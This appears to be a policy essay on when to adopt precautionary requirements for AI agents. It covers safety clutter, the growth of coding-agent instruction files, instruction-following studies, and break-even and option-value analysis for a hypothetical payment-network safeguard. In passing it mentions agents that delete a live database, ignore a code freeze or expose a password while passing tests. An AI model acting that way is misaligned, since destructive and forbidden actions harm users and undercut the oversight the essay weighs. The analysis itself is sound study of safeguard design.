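The four false alarms show how much the choice of remedy matters. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and scientists believed that new strains usually returned in force the next season. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme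 over a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had received 107 reports of the disease, including six deaths.

One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought that distribution would then take too long, as it had in the 1957 pandemic, when most of the available doses were still unused as the main outbreaks began. The decision not to wait was defensible given what they knew, but a plan to inject 200 million people had to meet a higher standard than a plan to store the vaccine, because any side effect would affect so many people.

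The mistake over saccharin did much less damage. After the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, the United States required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism didn't apply to humans, and the government dropped the requirement. The other two cases were a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, which it did less severely than feared, and a long reluctance to approve food irradiation.

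### Applying the versions to the payment network

If the group adapted the environmental versions to financial harm, the Rio wording wouldn't allow it to reject C merely because no payment network has yet collapsed in this way. The group could still reject C because it is too expensive or because nobody has shown that a proposed safeguard works.

The Wingspread version would put the burden of proof on the companies that want agents to use the network. They would have to show, perhaps with a test network, that it could survive the failure of a widely used model. This seems fair, since they would profit from the agents and have the best access to the relevant data. But the group would have to say how good the evidence must be, or the companies would not know when they had done enough.

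A version of the precautionary principle that treated any possible collapse as enough reason to act might lead the group to ban payment agents altogether. Sunstein's objection would then apply, because a ban would carry its own risks. For example, some of the banned agents might have detected fraud or kept payments moving when staff were unavailable.

Gardiner's conditions support C in some circumstances. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the failure, and the threat is realistic, so whether the conditions are met depends on how long payments would stop and how much the safeguard would cost. Most people would find a week without wages or food purchases unacceptable, but probably not an hour's delay. If C required every network to maintain a complete duplicate, the companies would care a great deal about the money they gave up.

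Steel's tests help the group choose between safeguards. One option is to transfer all of a failed model's work to another model automatically. The sudden load could make the backup fail too, which the 1990 telephone outage makes plausible. A version of the precautionary principle strict enough to require protection against the original failure would probably also recommend against this safeguard.

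Another option is to limit the share of a network's payments that can come from agents built on any one model. The limit might delay some payments and annoy the makers of popular models, but it has no obvious way of bringing down the network. It would be a very small burden today, when agents make few payments, and would start to restrict payments only as a shared fault became more dangerous.

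## What an unneeded requirement costs

A limit on each model's share of payments would impose very little burden today. Many proposals look equally light on their own, so a group that judges them one at a time may accept dozens. The unneeded ones can use up money and time, draw attention away from requirements that matter, conflict with other requirements, and make people respect the whole specification less.

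### Four kinds of cost

The expense and delay caused by an unneeded requirement are its easiest effects to measure. Suppose a coding agent asks for confirmation 200 times a day and its user takes 15 seconds to answer each time. The user loses 50 minutes a day, and the agent sits idle if it needs an answer while the user is at lunch.

The prompts also take up users' attention, and users can develop approval fatigue. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites research in which users approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. A better test would mix in some harmful requests and count how many the users refused.

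Requirements can also conflict. A rule that agents log every action may clash with a privacy rule that they delete personal data when a task ends. Each is sensible alone, but drafters who want both have to add an exception, which makes the document longer. The work needed to find such conflicts grows faster than the document, since 10 requirements form 45 pairs to check and 40 form 780.

Loss of respect for rules is the hardest harm to measure. People who consider a rule pointless may learn to complete the paperwork without changing how they work. They may then treat useful rules the same way.

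### Why requirements accumulate

In 2018 the safety researcher Drew Rae and his co-authors gave the name "safety clutter" to safety work that builds up and persists without making operations safer. They described three main ways it arises:

- duplication, when two activities do the same job;
- generalisation, when an organisation applies a precaution to places where the danger doesn't exist;
- over-specification, when a procedure prescribes more detail than the work needs.

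Duplication is sometimes useful. A second inspector who works independently may catch what the first one missed. Having the same worker describe the same hazard on two forms adds much less.

Rae and his co-authors attributed clutter to safety work being easier to add than to remove. A manager who introduces a form after an accident has visibly done something. If the form is useless, nobody is likely to find out, because serious accidents are rare with or without it. A manager who abolishes the form risks being blamed for the next accident, even if the form would not have prevented it. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of the organisations in the research demanded evidence before adding a safety activity.

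This descriptive evidence explains convincingly how useless work survives, but it doesn't establish how much of an organisation's safety work is useless, or whether accidents stay level when somebody removes it. Judging what counts as clutter is also difficult. The podcast episode *What is safety clutter?* lists three things to consider: whether an activity contributes to safety, how confident people are that it does, and whether they agree. Workers and managers could all be confident about a precaution against a rare disaster and still be wrong.

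More recent research on construction found the same imbalance. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that companies often responded to serious events with blanket requirements, which burdened work that didn't involve the original risk. This is a problem for supporters of the strict rule, because each of those requirements followed an incident.

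Instruction files for coding agents can be measured more precisely because a project's version history records every addition and deletion. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 software projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's life. The longer an instruction had been there, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file accounted for about two-thirds of all deleted instructions. After these rewrites, files typically grew faster than before.

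Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added an instruction. Suppose two instructions prevent the same mistake. A developer who removes either one sees no change, and may conclude that both are useless. Deleting both would bring the mistake back. To be certain which instructions are needed, the developer would have to test every combination, and the median file has 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion combinations. A note of the original reason for each instruction would avoid most of this work, but only 0.9% of instructions had one.

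Deletions might also become rarer with age because developers remove bad instructions early and keep the good ones, but a version of this explanation that Chakrabarti tested fitted the data poorly. An experiment supports the forgetting theory more directly. AI models maintained instructions for another model over 51 rounds of feedback. When they could keep notes on their reasons, they ended with 1.4% more instructions than a reference set. Without notes, they ended with 211% more, and the model that used the instructions did no better.

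### The nuclear backfit rule

Some regulators make it deliberately harder to add a requirement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule, 10 CFR 50.109, for changes that it wants to impose on existing nuclear plants, which it calls backfits. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The NRC's staff decide whether the proposal is a backfit. It is one if a new or reinterpreted requirement would change a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation.
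2. They check for exceptions. The NRC doesn't need to justify the cost of a change that brings a plant into line with existing requirements, provides adequate protection of the public, or defines what adequate protection means. It does have to document why the exception applies.
3. For any other backfit, they write a systematic analysis. This covers the expected change in public risk, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of installation and downtime, and any danger from making the plant more complicated.
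4. The Commission may impose the backfit only if it would substantially increase overall protection and the increase justifies the cost.

The NRC's 1990 guidelines describe the same division between cost-justified improvements and exceptions. In mid-2026, the rule still required a documented analysis and a substantial increase in protection, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* carried a notice in June that pending documents would modify some of its content.

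In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding how much protection was adequate. The NRC reissued the rule the next year and made clear that it could consider cost only for protection beyond that level.

Under the backfit rule, the NRC can impose a requirement against an accident that has never happened if its analysts can show that the expected benefit is large enough. The strict rule would require an incident or a working system first. The backfit rule does, however, depend on credible estimates. After the Fukushima accident, NRC staff proposed adding filters to the vents of American reactors similar to Fukushima's, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure. The estimated cost exceeded the benefits the staff could express in money, so they relied partly on benefits they couldn't.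 In 2013 the commissioners declined to order the filters, though they did order vents that would work in a severe accident.

A group could adapt this procedure for the payment network in Requirement C. The group would have to decide what level of service the public must have whatever the cost, perhaps enough to pay wages and buy food, and require a cost analysis for anything beyond that. The procedure would slow the growth of the specification, but removing existing requirements would take a separate mechanism, such as an expiry date.

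### How many instructions a model can follow

An AI agent's instruction file is a specification that goes into the model's context, the text it processes while working. Each extra line could make the model less likely to follow the others, and researchers can test this directly.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write business reports that included up to 500 specified words. At 500, even the best models included only 68% of them. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so the company enlarged the test and put the new limit for leading models at around 2,000 instructions.

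But including a word is an unusually simple instruction. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under a mix of rules about length, paragraphs, opening and closing text, and words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of its essays when there were 10 rules, but in none when there were 80.

A collapse like this exaggerates the harm that unneeded rules do to useful ones. A model with more rules has more chances to break one, and it may not matter if the broken rule was pointless. What matters is whether the model becomes less likely to follow a given useful rule. If failures are independent and all *n* rules are equally hard, and a share *s* of responses meets every rule, the average success rate for each rule is *s* to the power of 1/*n*. Applied to Eliav's results for Sonnet 5, this gives:

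| Rules | Essays that met every rule | Implied success rate per rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 94% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 24% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | Cannot be calculated this way |

On these assumptions, about one essay in 150 would break a given useful rule if there were 10 rules, and about one in 28 would if there were 40. Compliance with that one rule would fall much less than the share of perfect essays, but the same decline would still be serious for a rule against deleting customers' data.

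The assumptions are only approximate. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints at a time and found that failures were nearly independent. But some constraints were much harder to maintain than others. On average, each extra constraint reduced the success rate per constraint to about 92% of its previous level. The rate fell most for constraints that a model had to track throughout its answer and barely fell for simple yes-or-no decisions. A rule to ask before deleting data might be closer to a yes-or-no decision, but a model might also easily lose track of it over hours of work. Neither study tested this.

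### Instruction files in real projects

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, giving four coding agents 438 programming tasks. Of these, 300 came from popular projects that had no instruction files, and 138 came from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written them. The agents attempted every task without a file and with one generated by an AI model. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' files. An attempt counted as a success if the code passed the task's tests.

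The files made no statistically significant difference to the success rate. AI-written files lowered the average rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and 2 on the others, while developers' files raised it by 2.4. Running the agents cost 20% to 23% more with AI-written files and up to 19% more with developers' files. The agents followed the files' instructions. For example, they used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also searched more files and ran more tests, which helps explain the extra cost.

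This is good evidence that developers shouldn't add instructions on the assumption that more guidance means better code. It is weak evidence about safety instructions, because Gloaguen and colleagues did not measure security, and an agent could pass every test and still expose a password or ignore a code freeze. The cost result is in dispute. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit to task success, but it cites another study in which instruction files made agents faster and reduced their output.

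There is also little sign that a long file weakens the individual instructions in it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that file length had no significant effect on their results. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 coding sessions in which neither length nor conflicting instructions significantly affected how well agents followed the file. These results may differ from those of the essay tests because every rule applied to every essay, whereas most lines in an instruction file don't apply to most tasks. For example, an agent fixing a spelling mistake can ignore the rules about databases.

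### Adding a rule after each mistake

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, applies something close to the incident half of the strict rule to his own agents. He wrote in early 2026 that each line in the instruction file for Ghostty, his terminal program, addressed something an agent had done wrong, and that the additions had almost completely stopped those mistakes. He also builds tools to prevent errors, such as scripts that let an agent run only the relevant tests.

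Hashimoto's practice shows that an experienced developer can keep an instruction file useful by adding a line only after a mistake, at least when mistakes are as easy to undo as they usually are in coding. But he can't tell which mistakes would have stopped anyway when he changed to a newer model unless he runs the same tasks with and without each line.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran that comparison on a small scale. During six weeks of a personal project, every agent mistake that seemed likely to recur led to a written rule or an automatic check. The rule text tripled in 41 days. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then recreated five past failures, with and without their fixes, and the agent completed four of the tasks. In three of the four, the old mistake didn't happen even without the fix. The fourth mistake, an out-of-date count in a document, did return, and an automatic check stopped it every time.

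The experiment used only three runs per condition, so it can't show that the three fixes were unnecessary. At 95% confidence, three clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. One of the fixes guarded against a command that had wiped out uncommitted notes, and removing it after three good runs would be rash. The results suggest that a requirement based on a real incident can become unneeded when the model improves. The strict rule can't prevent this, because it tests a requirement only when it is first adopted.

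Many developers add rules in a similar way. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, surveyed 99 developers who use AI coding tools. Respondents could choose several answers, and 77 said they revised rules to correct AI errors, while 48 said they added rules when the AI made mistakes. But in the histories of 83 projects, only 32 of the 504 rule changes with a clear reason were corrections. Most of the others extended the rules to new parts of a project or added background information. Developers may remember frustrating mistakes more vividly than routine updates, and the histories may undercount corrections because a mistake in a chat with an agent often leaves no trace in the project's files.

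Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one. Cai and colleagues write that corrections typically add prohibitions, but they identified corrections partly by their prohibitive wording, so we can't tell from their data how often developers respond to errors with prohibitions.

Adding rules only after a failure can also fill a file with minor requirements while leaving out the most important one. Agents make small mistakes much more often than disastrous ones, so a developer who adds a line after each mistake may collect twenty about formatting before the first about deleting a database. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues found that developers rated rules about a system's overall design as the most important, but their files contained more rules about workflow and coding details.

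### Requirements outside the model's context

The evidence on crowded prompts applies only to requirements written into a prompt, and developers can enforce many requirements in software instead. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises them to put anything that must hold into a permission rule, because the model receives its instruction file as context and may not follow it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a system that turned written instructions into automatic checks and raised compliance from 67% to 88%.

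Once software enforces a rule, developers can often delete the written version. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) warns that repeating rules that tools already check may distract a model from more important rules, including safety policies. For Requirement A, a lock on irreversible deletion could add nothing to the agent's context until the agent tried to delete something, though the lock could also block legitimate work.

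Requirements on an organisation take up people's attention rather than a model's, so the research on safety clutter is more relevant to them, although it lacks comparable measurements. A company with 80 reporting duties can hire more staff or divide the work among departments, which a single model writing an essay can't do. But its staff can become cynical about pointless duties and stay cynical from one year to the next.

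Network operators could meet Requirement C by building a limit on each model's share of payments into their own software. This would add nothing to an agent's instructions, so the instruction-count studies give operators no reason to reject the limit. Their main expense might be finding out which model each agent uses, since developers can switch models without telling the network and some may not want to disclose their supplier. Operators would need a system to verify which model each agent uses, and they would have to maintain that system even while agents made too few payments for the limit to matter.

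## How to weigh admitting now against waiting

Verifying each agent's model would cost money every year, while the collapse it helps to prevent might never happen. A group can work out how likely a collapse must be for the requirement to be worth its cost.

### The break-even probability

Take a single period, such as a year, and four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the harm occurs in that period if the group leaves the requirement out;
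- *L*, the size of the harm;
- *e*, the share of the harm that the requirement would avert;
- *C*, the cost of the requirement for the period (an italic *C* is always a cost, never Requirement C).

On average, the requirement averts harm worth *p* × *e* × *L*. The group should admit it if that exceeds *C*, which happens when *p* is above

*C* / (*eL*)

As an invented example, suppose a limit on each model's share of payments costs $2 million a year, a collapse of the network would cost $10 billion, and the limit would prevent 30% of that harm. The limit would then save $3 billion in a collapse, so it is worth having if the chance of a collapse in a given year is greater than $2 million divided by $3 billion, or 1 in 1,500.

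The threshold depends on whose losses the group counts. A payment company that would bear only 1% of the harm, and counted only its own losses, would set the threshold at 1 in 15. The formula also treats a $10 billion loss as exactly 5,000 times as bad as a $2 million one. A group that would pay extra to avoid a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance, should use a somewhat lower threshold.

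### Waiting for the first incident

The formula assumes that the group can decide only once. In practice, the group can leave the requirement out, watch what happens and decide again.

Suppose there are two periods and a 10% chance that a hazard is real. A real hazard has a 50% chance of causing an incident in each period, and each incident does harm *L*. While in force, the requirement prevents all of this harm and costs *C* per period. For simplicity, later losses count as much as earlier ones.

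Admitting the requirement at the start costs 2*C*. A group that waits for an incident pays nothing at first and admits the requirement for the second period only if an incident occurs in the first. It faces four possibilities:

| What happens | Probability | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| The hazard isn't real | 0.9 | 0 |
| Real hazard, incident in the first period | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | *L* + *C* |
| Real hazard, incident only in the second period | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 | *L* |
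| Real hazard, no incident | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0 |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives an average cost of 0.075*L* + 0.05*C* for waiting. Admitting now costs 2*C*, which is less than this if 1.95*C* < 0.075*L*, or *L* > 26*C*.

Suppose the group could learn nothing from the first period, perhaps because nobody would notice an incident. It would then choose between admitting the requirement for both periods, at a cost of 2*C*, and never admitting it, at an average loss of 0.1*L*. Admitting it would be better whenever *L* exceeded 20*C*. The chance to learn raises that threshold to 26*C*, so supporters of the strict rule are right that waiting has value.

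But waiting can save at most 0.45*C* on average, which happens when *L* is 20*C* and the average cost falls from 2*C* to 1.55*C*. The cost of waiting by mistake grows with the size of the harm. If *L* is 1,000*C*, waiting costs about 75*C* on average, while admitting now still costs 2*C*.

The value of waiting also depends on how soon a real hazard would cause an incident. If an incident were certain in each period, the chance to learn would raise the threshold from 10*C* to 19*C*. If the probability were only 1% per period, the threshold would rise from 1,000*C* to about 1,005*C*. A group that waits for an incident therefore learns most about frequent failures and almost nothing about rare ones, which include most of the disasters that precautionary requirements address.

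### Changing the assumptions

In the example, the harm from an incident ends with the period. Suppose instead that it persists, so that a first-period incident causes a loss of *L* again in the second. The average loss from waiting rises to 0.125*L* + 0.05*C*, and the threshold falls to 15.6*C*. Part of the fall reflects the greater total harm. In the extreme case, the first incident destroys whatever the requirement was meant to protect, so the group can't use what it learns from the incident to protect it.

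Adding a requirement later may also cost more than including it from the start. If it costs ten times as much in the second period, the threshold falls from 26*C* to 20*C*, its value when the group can learn nothing. The late requirement then costs as much as the average harm it would prevent, so the group gains nothing by acting on what it has learned.

Testing can make waiting the better choice. Suppose researchers could establish by the end of the first period, without an incident, whether the hazard is real. A group that waited for their answer would have an average loss of 0.05*L* + 0.1*C*. If the group could never remove a requirement once admitted, admitting it now would be better only if *L* exceeded 38*C*.

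Unlike an incident, however, a test can usually take place while the requirement is in force. If the group could drop the requirement at no cost when the researchers found no hazard, admitting now would cost only 1.1*C* on average, and the threshold would fall back to 20*C*. A slow test is therefore a reason to wait mainly when requirements are hard to remove. If researchers could finish a test before the first period began, the group should pay up to 1.8*C* for it rather than admit the requirement without it.

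| Assumption | Admit now if *L* exceeds |
|---|---:|
| The group learns only from incidents | 26*C* |
| The group can learn nothing | 20*C* |
| Harm from a first-period incident persists | 15.6*C* |
| Adding the requirement later costs ten times as much | 20*C* |
| A test settles the matter after one period, and the requirement is permanent | 38*C* |
| The same test, but the group can remove the requirement freely | 20*C* |

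*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a similar choice for companies considering adopting AI. A pilot project costs less than full deployment and teaches a company things about its own operations that it can't learn by waiting. The paper also cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that postponing a decision doesn't always preserve an option. To preserve one, the decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime and a real decision to make at the end. A standards group that shelves a proposal without arranging for anyone to reopen it has probably rejected it.

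The group would also have to choose when to run a test. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the timing of a period of safety research during AI development. Later research may be more productive because stronger AI systems can help with it, and the results have less time to go out of date. But people bear the unreduced risk until the research is done, so a delay is worthwhile only if the extra protection later outweighs that risk. If research is equally productive at any time and its results stay valid, the best choice in the model is to do the research first.

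### Irreversible choices

Economists studied the general problem in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a natural area or develop it when nobody yet knew what it was worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan to build a ring road through public forests around Paris. Leaving a forest standing lets a planner decide later whether to cut it down, while cutting it down is permanent.

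The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the result with a forest that farmers want to clear. Keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to be ecologically valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. To complete the example, suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

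Permanent preservation is worth 190 on average, less than immediate clearing, so a planner choosing between the two will clear the forest. But the planner could also wait, then keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise. That is worth 230 on average, the midpoint of 320 and 140. Economists call the gain of 30 over immediate clearing the quasi-option value. It comes entirely from information, so, as the OECD points out, waiting gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

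Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the original proofs covered choices that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. Later economists found exceptions when people can choose any amount, though Narain and colleagues argue that genuine exceptions are unusual. A standards group generally has to admit a requirement or leave it out, so the original result is more relevant.

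While a standards group waits, companies continue to deploy agents without the safeguard, and the resulting harm may be irreversible. This differs from the forest example, where waiting means that the loggers stay at home. The strict rule therefore may not favor waiting here, although its supporters might conclude that it does.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how irreversibility can favour either acting now or waiting. In his example, a policy to eliminate a pollutant has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and is expected to prevent $2.5 billion of damage, so adopting it now is better than never adopting it. Waiting ten years is better still, by $87 million, because people will then know whether each ton of pollution does $10 or $30 of damage a year, and can adopt the policy only if the damage is high.

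Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time. If the pollutant disappears from the environment half as fast, adopting the policy now becomes better than waiting by $162 million, although slower decay also raises the damage at stake to $3 billion. If the pollutant decays as before but society can recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it, acting now is better by $98 million. The case for acting early is therefore stronger when the damage is more permanent or the policy's costs are easier to recover.

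If the possible damage is $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, even though the average damage is the same. Waiting is useful because it can spare society a policy it doesn't need, and this benefit is greatest when the pollution might prove harmless. So greater uncertainty isn't in itself an argument for precaution, though it can be if it also raises the harm people expect on average.

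Pindyck's *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) concludes that greater uncertainty and faster learning strengthen both considerations. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) makes a similar point about climate policy, where both the warming and the money spent to prevent it may be irreversible. Sunstein accepts "wait and learn" only when people lose very little by deferring action. In a climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if knowledge grows quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a nearby tipping point favour early action.

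### Learning from use

Agents could become harder to change as more businesses rely on them. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the two-period example, this would make a requirement much more expensive to add later.

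Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. This applies to requirements as much as to technologies. For example, operators could raise or remove a limit on each model's share of payments by changing a setting, but they could not recover money spent on a duplicate network.

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that managing risks has tended to be harder when people have only just identified how the harm arises, when the harm depends heavily on how society responds, or when the technology's capabilities are broad and loosely defined. AI agents have capabilities of this kind, and the harm from a payment panic would depend heavily on how society responds.

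The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning by trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until they can show it is safe. He thought this demand would leave people less safe, because they discover many dangers, and many remedies, only by trying things. He generally preferred resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm, to anticipation, the attempt to prevent specific harms. But he accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

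The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that trial and error requires errors to be small and people to be able to recognise and correct them quickly. A file spoiled by a coding agent in a project with good backups meets these conditions, but the collapse of a payment network doesn't, because the first error could be enormous.

Requirement C fits Wildavsky's view better than it might seem to. Nobody can predict which fault will affect a popular model, so he would have good reason to oppose a long list of rules against particular faults. But Requirement C requires the network to keep running whatever the fault is, which is the kind of resilience he favors.

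People can also learn from use while limiting how much they risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that gradually scales up a technology and can't scale it back down. Both greater use and the passage of time reveal whether the technology is harmful, and the company is more willing to take risks than society would like. The regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and changes as evidence arrives. Operators could apply the same idea to payment agents by letting each model's share grow as tests succeed.

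The guarantee protects the regulator even if it doesn't know what the company knows or wants. But the regulator can still estimate the danger poorly, because it sets the cap using its own beliefs about how likely the technology is to be harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

### The calculation for Requirements A and B

For Requirement A, the confirmation step before irreversible deletion, most of the cost is users' time. Suppose a user answers ten prompts a week, each takes 15 seconds, and the user's time is worth $60 an hour. The prompts then cost about $130 a year. If losing a live database would cost $50,000 and the prompts would prevent half of such losses, they are worth their cost when the chance of a loss without them is above about 1 in 190 a year. That risk seems plausible for an agent with routine access to live data, since the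 Replit deletion happened within days of ordinary use, though one case can't establish the rate.

If the agent instead asked for confirmation 200 times every working day, the prompts would cost about $12,500 a year and the threshold would rise to 50%, or higher if approval fatigue made the prompts less effective. The calculation therefore supports a narrow version of A much more strongly than a broad one.

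Before any incident, developers with good backups could reasonably have waited to decide on A, because the failure would have become apparent fairly soon and done limited harm.

Requirement B, the common log format, is harder to fit into the formula because its benefit comes from helping people learn from incidents. In the two-period example, suppose that without common logs investigators can explain only half of all incidents, and that the group can't admit a requirement after an unexplained incident. The average cost of waiting then rises from 0.075*L* + 0.05*C* to 0.0875*L* + 0.025*C*. If *L* is 20*C*, common logs save a little over a fifth of *C* per hazard.

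That is a small saving, but the same logs would help with every hazard the group had decided to wait on. With 30 such hazards, the total saving would be nearly 7*C*. People who want to base requirements on incidents therefore have a particular reason to support B.

Waiting on B could let every maker develop its own format, and converting them later would be expensive, but a group that chooses too early may leave everybody stuck with a poor format. Supporting two formats during a trial would cost more at first but keep the choice open.

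### Deciding on Requirement C without a probability

The obvious objection for Requirement C is that nobody knows *p*. The group could make up a number, but its members would probably not agree on it, and the result would look more precise than it is.

One alternative is to use a range. If experts put the annual chance of a collapse between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, then with the earlier figures the payment limit would avert an average of $30,000 to $30 million in harm a year, at a cost of $2 million. This range includes the threshold of 1 in 1,500, so it doesn't show whether the limit is worth its cost. If the lowest credible estimate were 1 in 1,000, the group could admit the limit without agreeing on a more precise estimate.

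If the group averaged the estimates, the highest one would largely determine the result. Giving the 1-in-100 estimate a weight of only about 7%, and the 1-in-100,000 estimate the rest, would be enough to justify the limit. Members who favour C would then have a reason to find a pessimistic expert, and their opponents would have a reason to exclude one. The group should instead spend its time examining whether the high estimate has a plausible mechanism.

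Worst-case reasoning doesn't use probabilities. If a collapse occurs, the limit reduces the loss from $10 billion to $7 billion, so a group that looked only at the worst outcome would admit it. The group would do so at any cost below $3 billion a year, however unlikely the collapse, which is hard to defend outside the restricted conditions that Gardiner proposed. The limit could also have a bad worst case if it moved payments from a reliable model to an unreliable one during a crisis.

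Break-even analysis is more useful here. The group calculates the threshold without estimating *p*, then asks only whether *p* is likely to be above it. If one member puts the risk at 1 in 50 and another at 1 in 500, both should support a limit with a threshold of 1 in 1,500, because both estimates are above it.

The group can also divide the question into parts that are easier to study. A collapse requires a serious fault in a widely used model and a network that fails to cope with it. If such a fault occurs once in ten years and just 1 in 150 of these faults causes a collapse, the annual risk reaches 1 in 1,500. Outage records from model providers would help estimate how often serious faults occur. The test network described earlier could help estimate how often they would cause a collapse, but it would need to reproduce many kinds of fault, because surviving the same one 150 times would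 prove little.

The other inputs are also uncertain. If the limit would avert only 3% of the harm, or if a collapse would cost $1 billion, the threshold rises to 1 in 150. If both are true, the threshold rises to 1 in 15 and the case for the limit becomes weak. The group may learn more by testing whether the safeguard works than by arguing about *p*.

The annual risk is probably well below 1 in 1,500 while agents make few payments, but operators need time to build the system that identifies each agent's model. If building it would take three years, and the group expects the annual risk to pass the threshold in five, the group has about two years to study the problem before it must decide. During that time, it should watch the growth of agent traffic rather than wait for a collapse, which would probably come too late to guide the decision.

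How confident a group must be about *p* depends on the safeguard. Suppose a complete duplicate network would cost $500 million a year and avert 90% of the harm. Its threshold would be about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 1,500 for the payment limit. A group could be very unsure how likely a collapse is and still have good reason to prepare the limit and reject the duplicate.

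## The dispute over AI rules made before harm

Legislators face the same question of how sure they must be before they act. Since 2024 many politicians, researchers and investors have called for "evidence-based AI policy", often to oppose rules against catastrophes that haven't happened. Their opponents reply that some of the missing evidence will appear only if the law requires someone to collect it. Few people on either side would accept the strict rule, and the two sides now agree on more than their slogans suggest.

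### The case for a high bar

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned, but nobody has records of other civilisations that built advanced AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late. They add that governments must still set priorities, and give alien invasion as an example of a risk that governments don't worry much about.

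This is a strong objection to any policy that depends on a precise estimate, but it is weaker against a break-even calculation, which only requires judging whether the risk exceeds a threshold. It also applies to reassuring claims, since people who can't estimate a risk can't show that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this by favouring policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

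*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls for governments to reduce uncertainty and to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the institute in 2026 and written by the same authors, argues that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. It concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because it is easier to justify imposing rules on AI companies than on everybody else.

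Requirement C, the payment-network proposal, is a resilience measure, so the case for it doesn't depend on beliefs about superintelligence. Two of the best-known critics of AI catastrophe estimates therefore have reason to support it, but the strict rule excludes it.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued more generally in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". This implies that a lower standard could be enough for less committal policy, which fits the earlier finding that cheap, reversible safeguards need less evidence.

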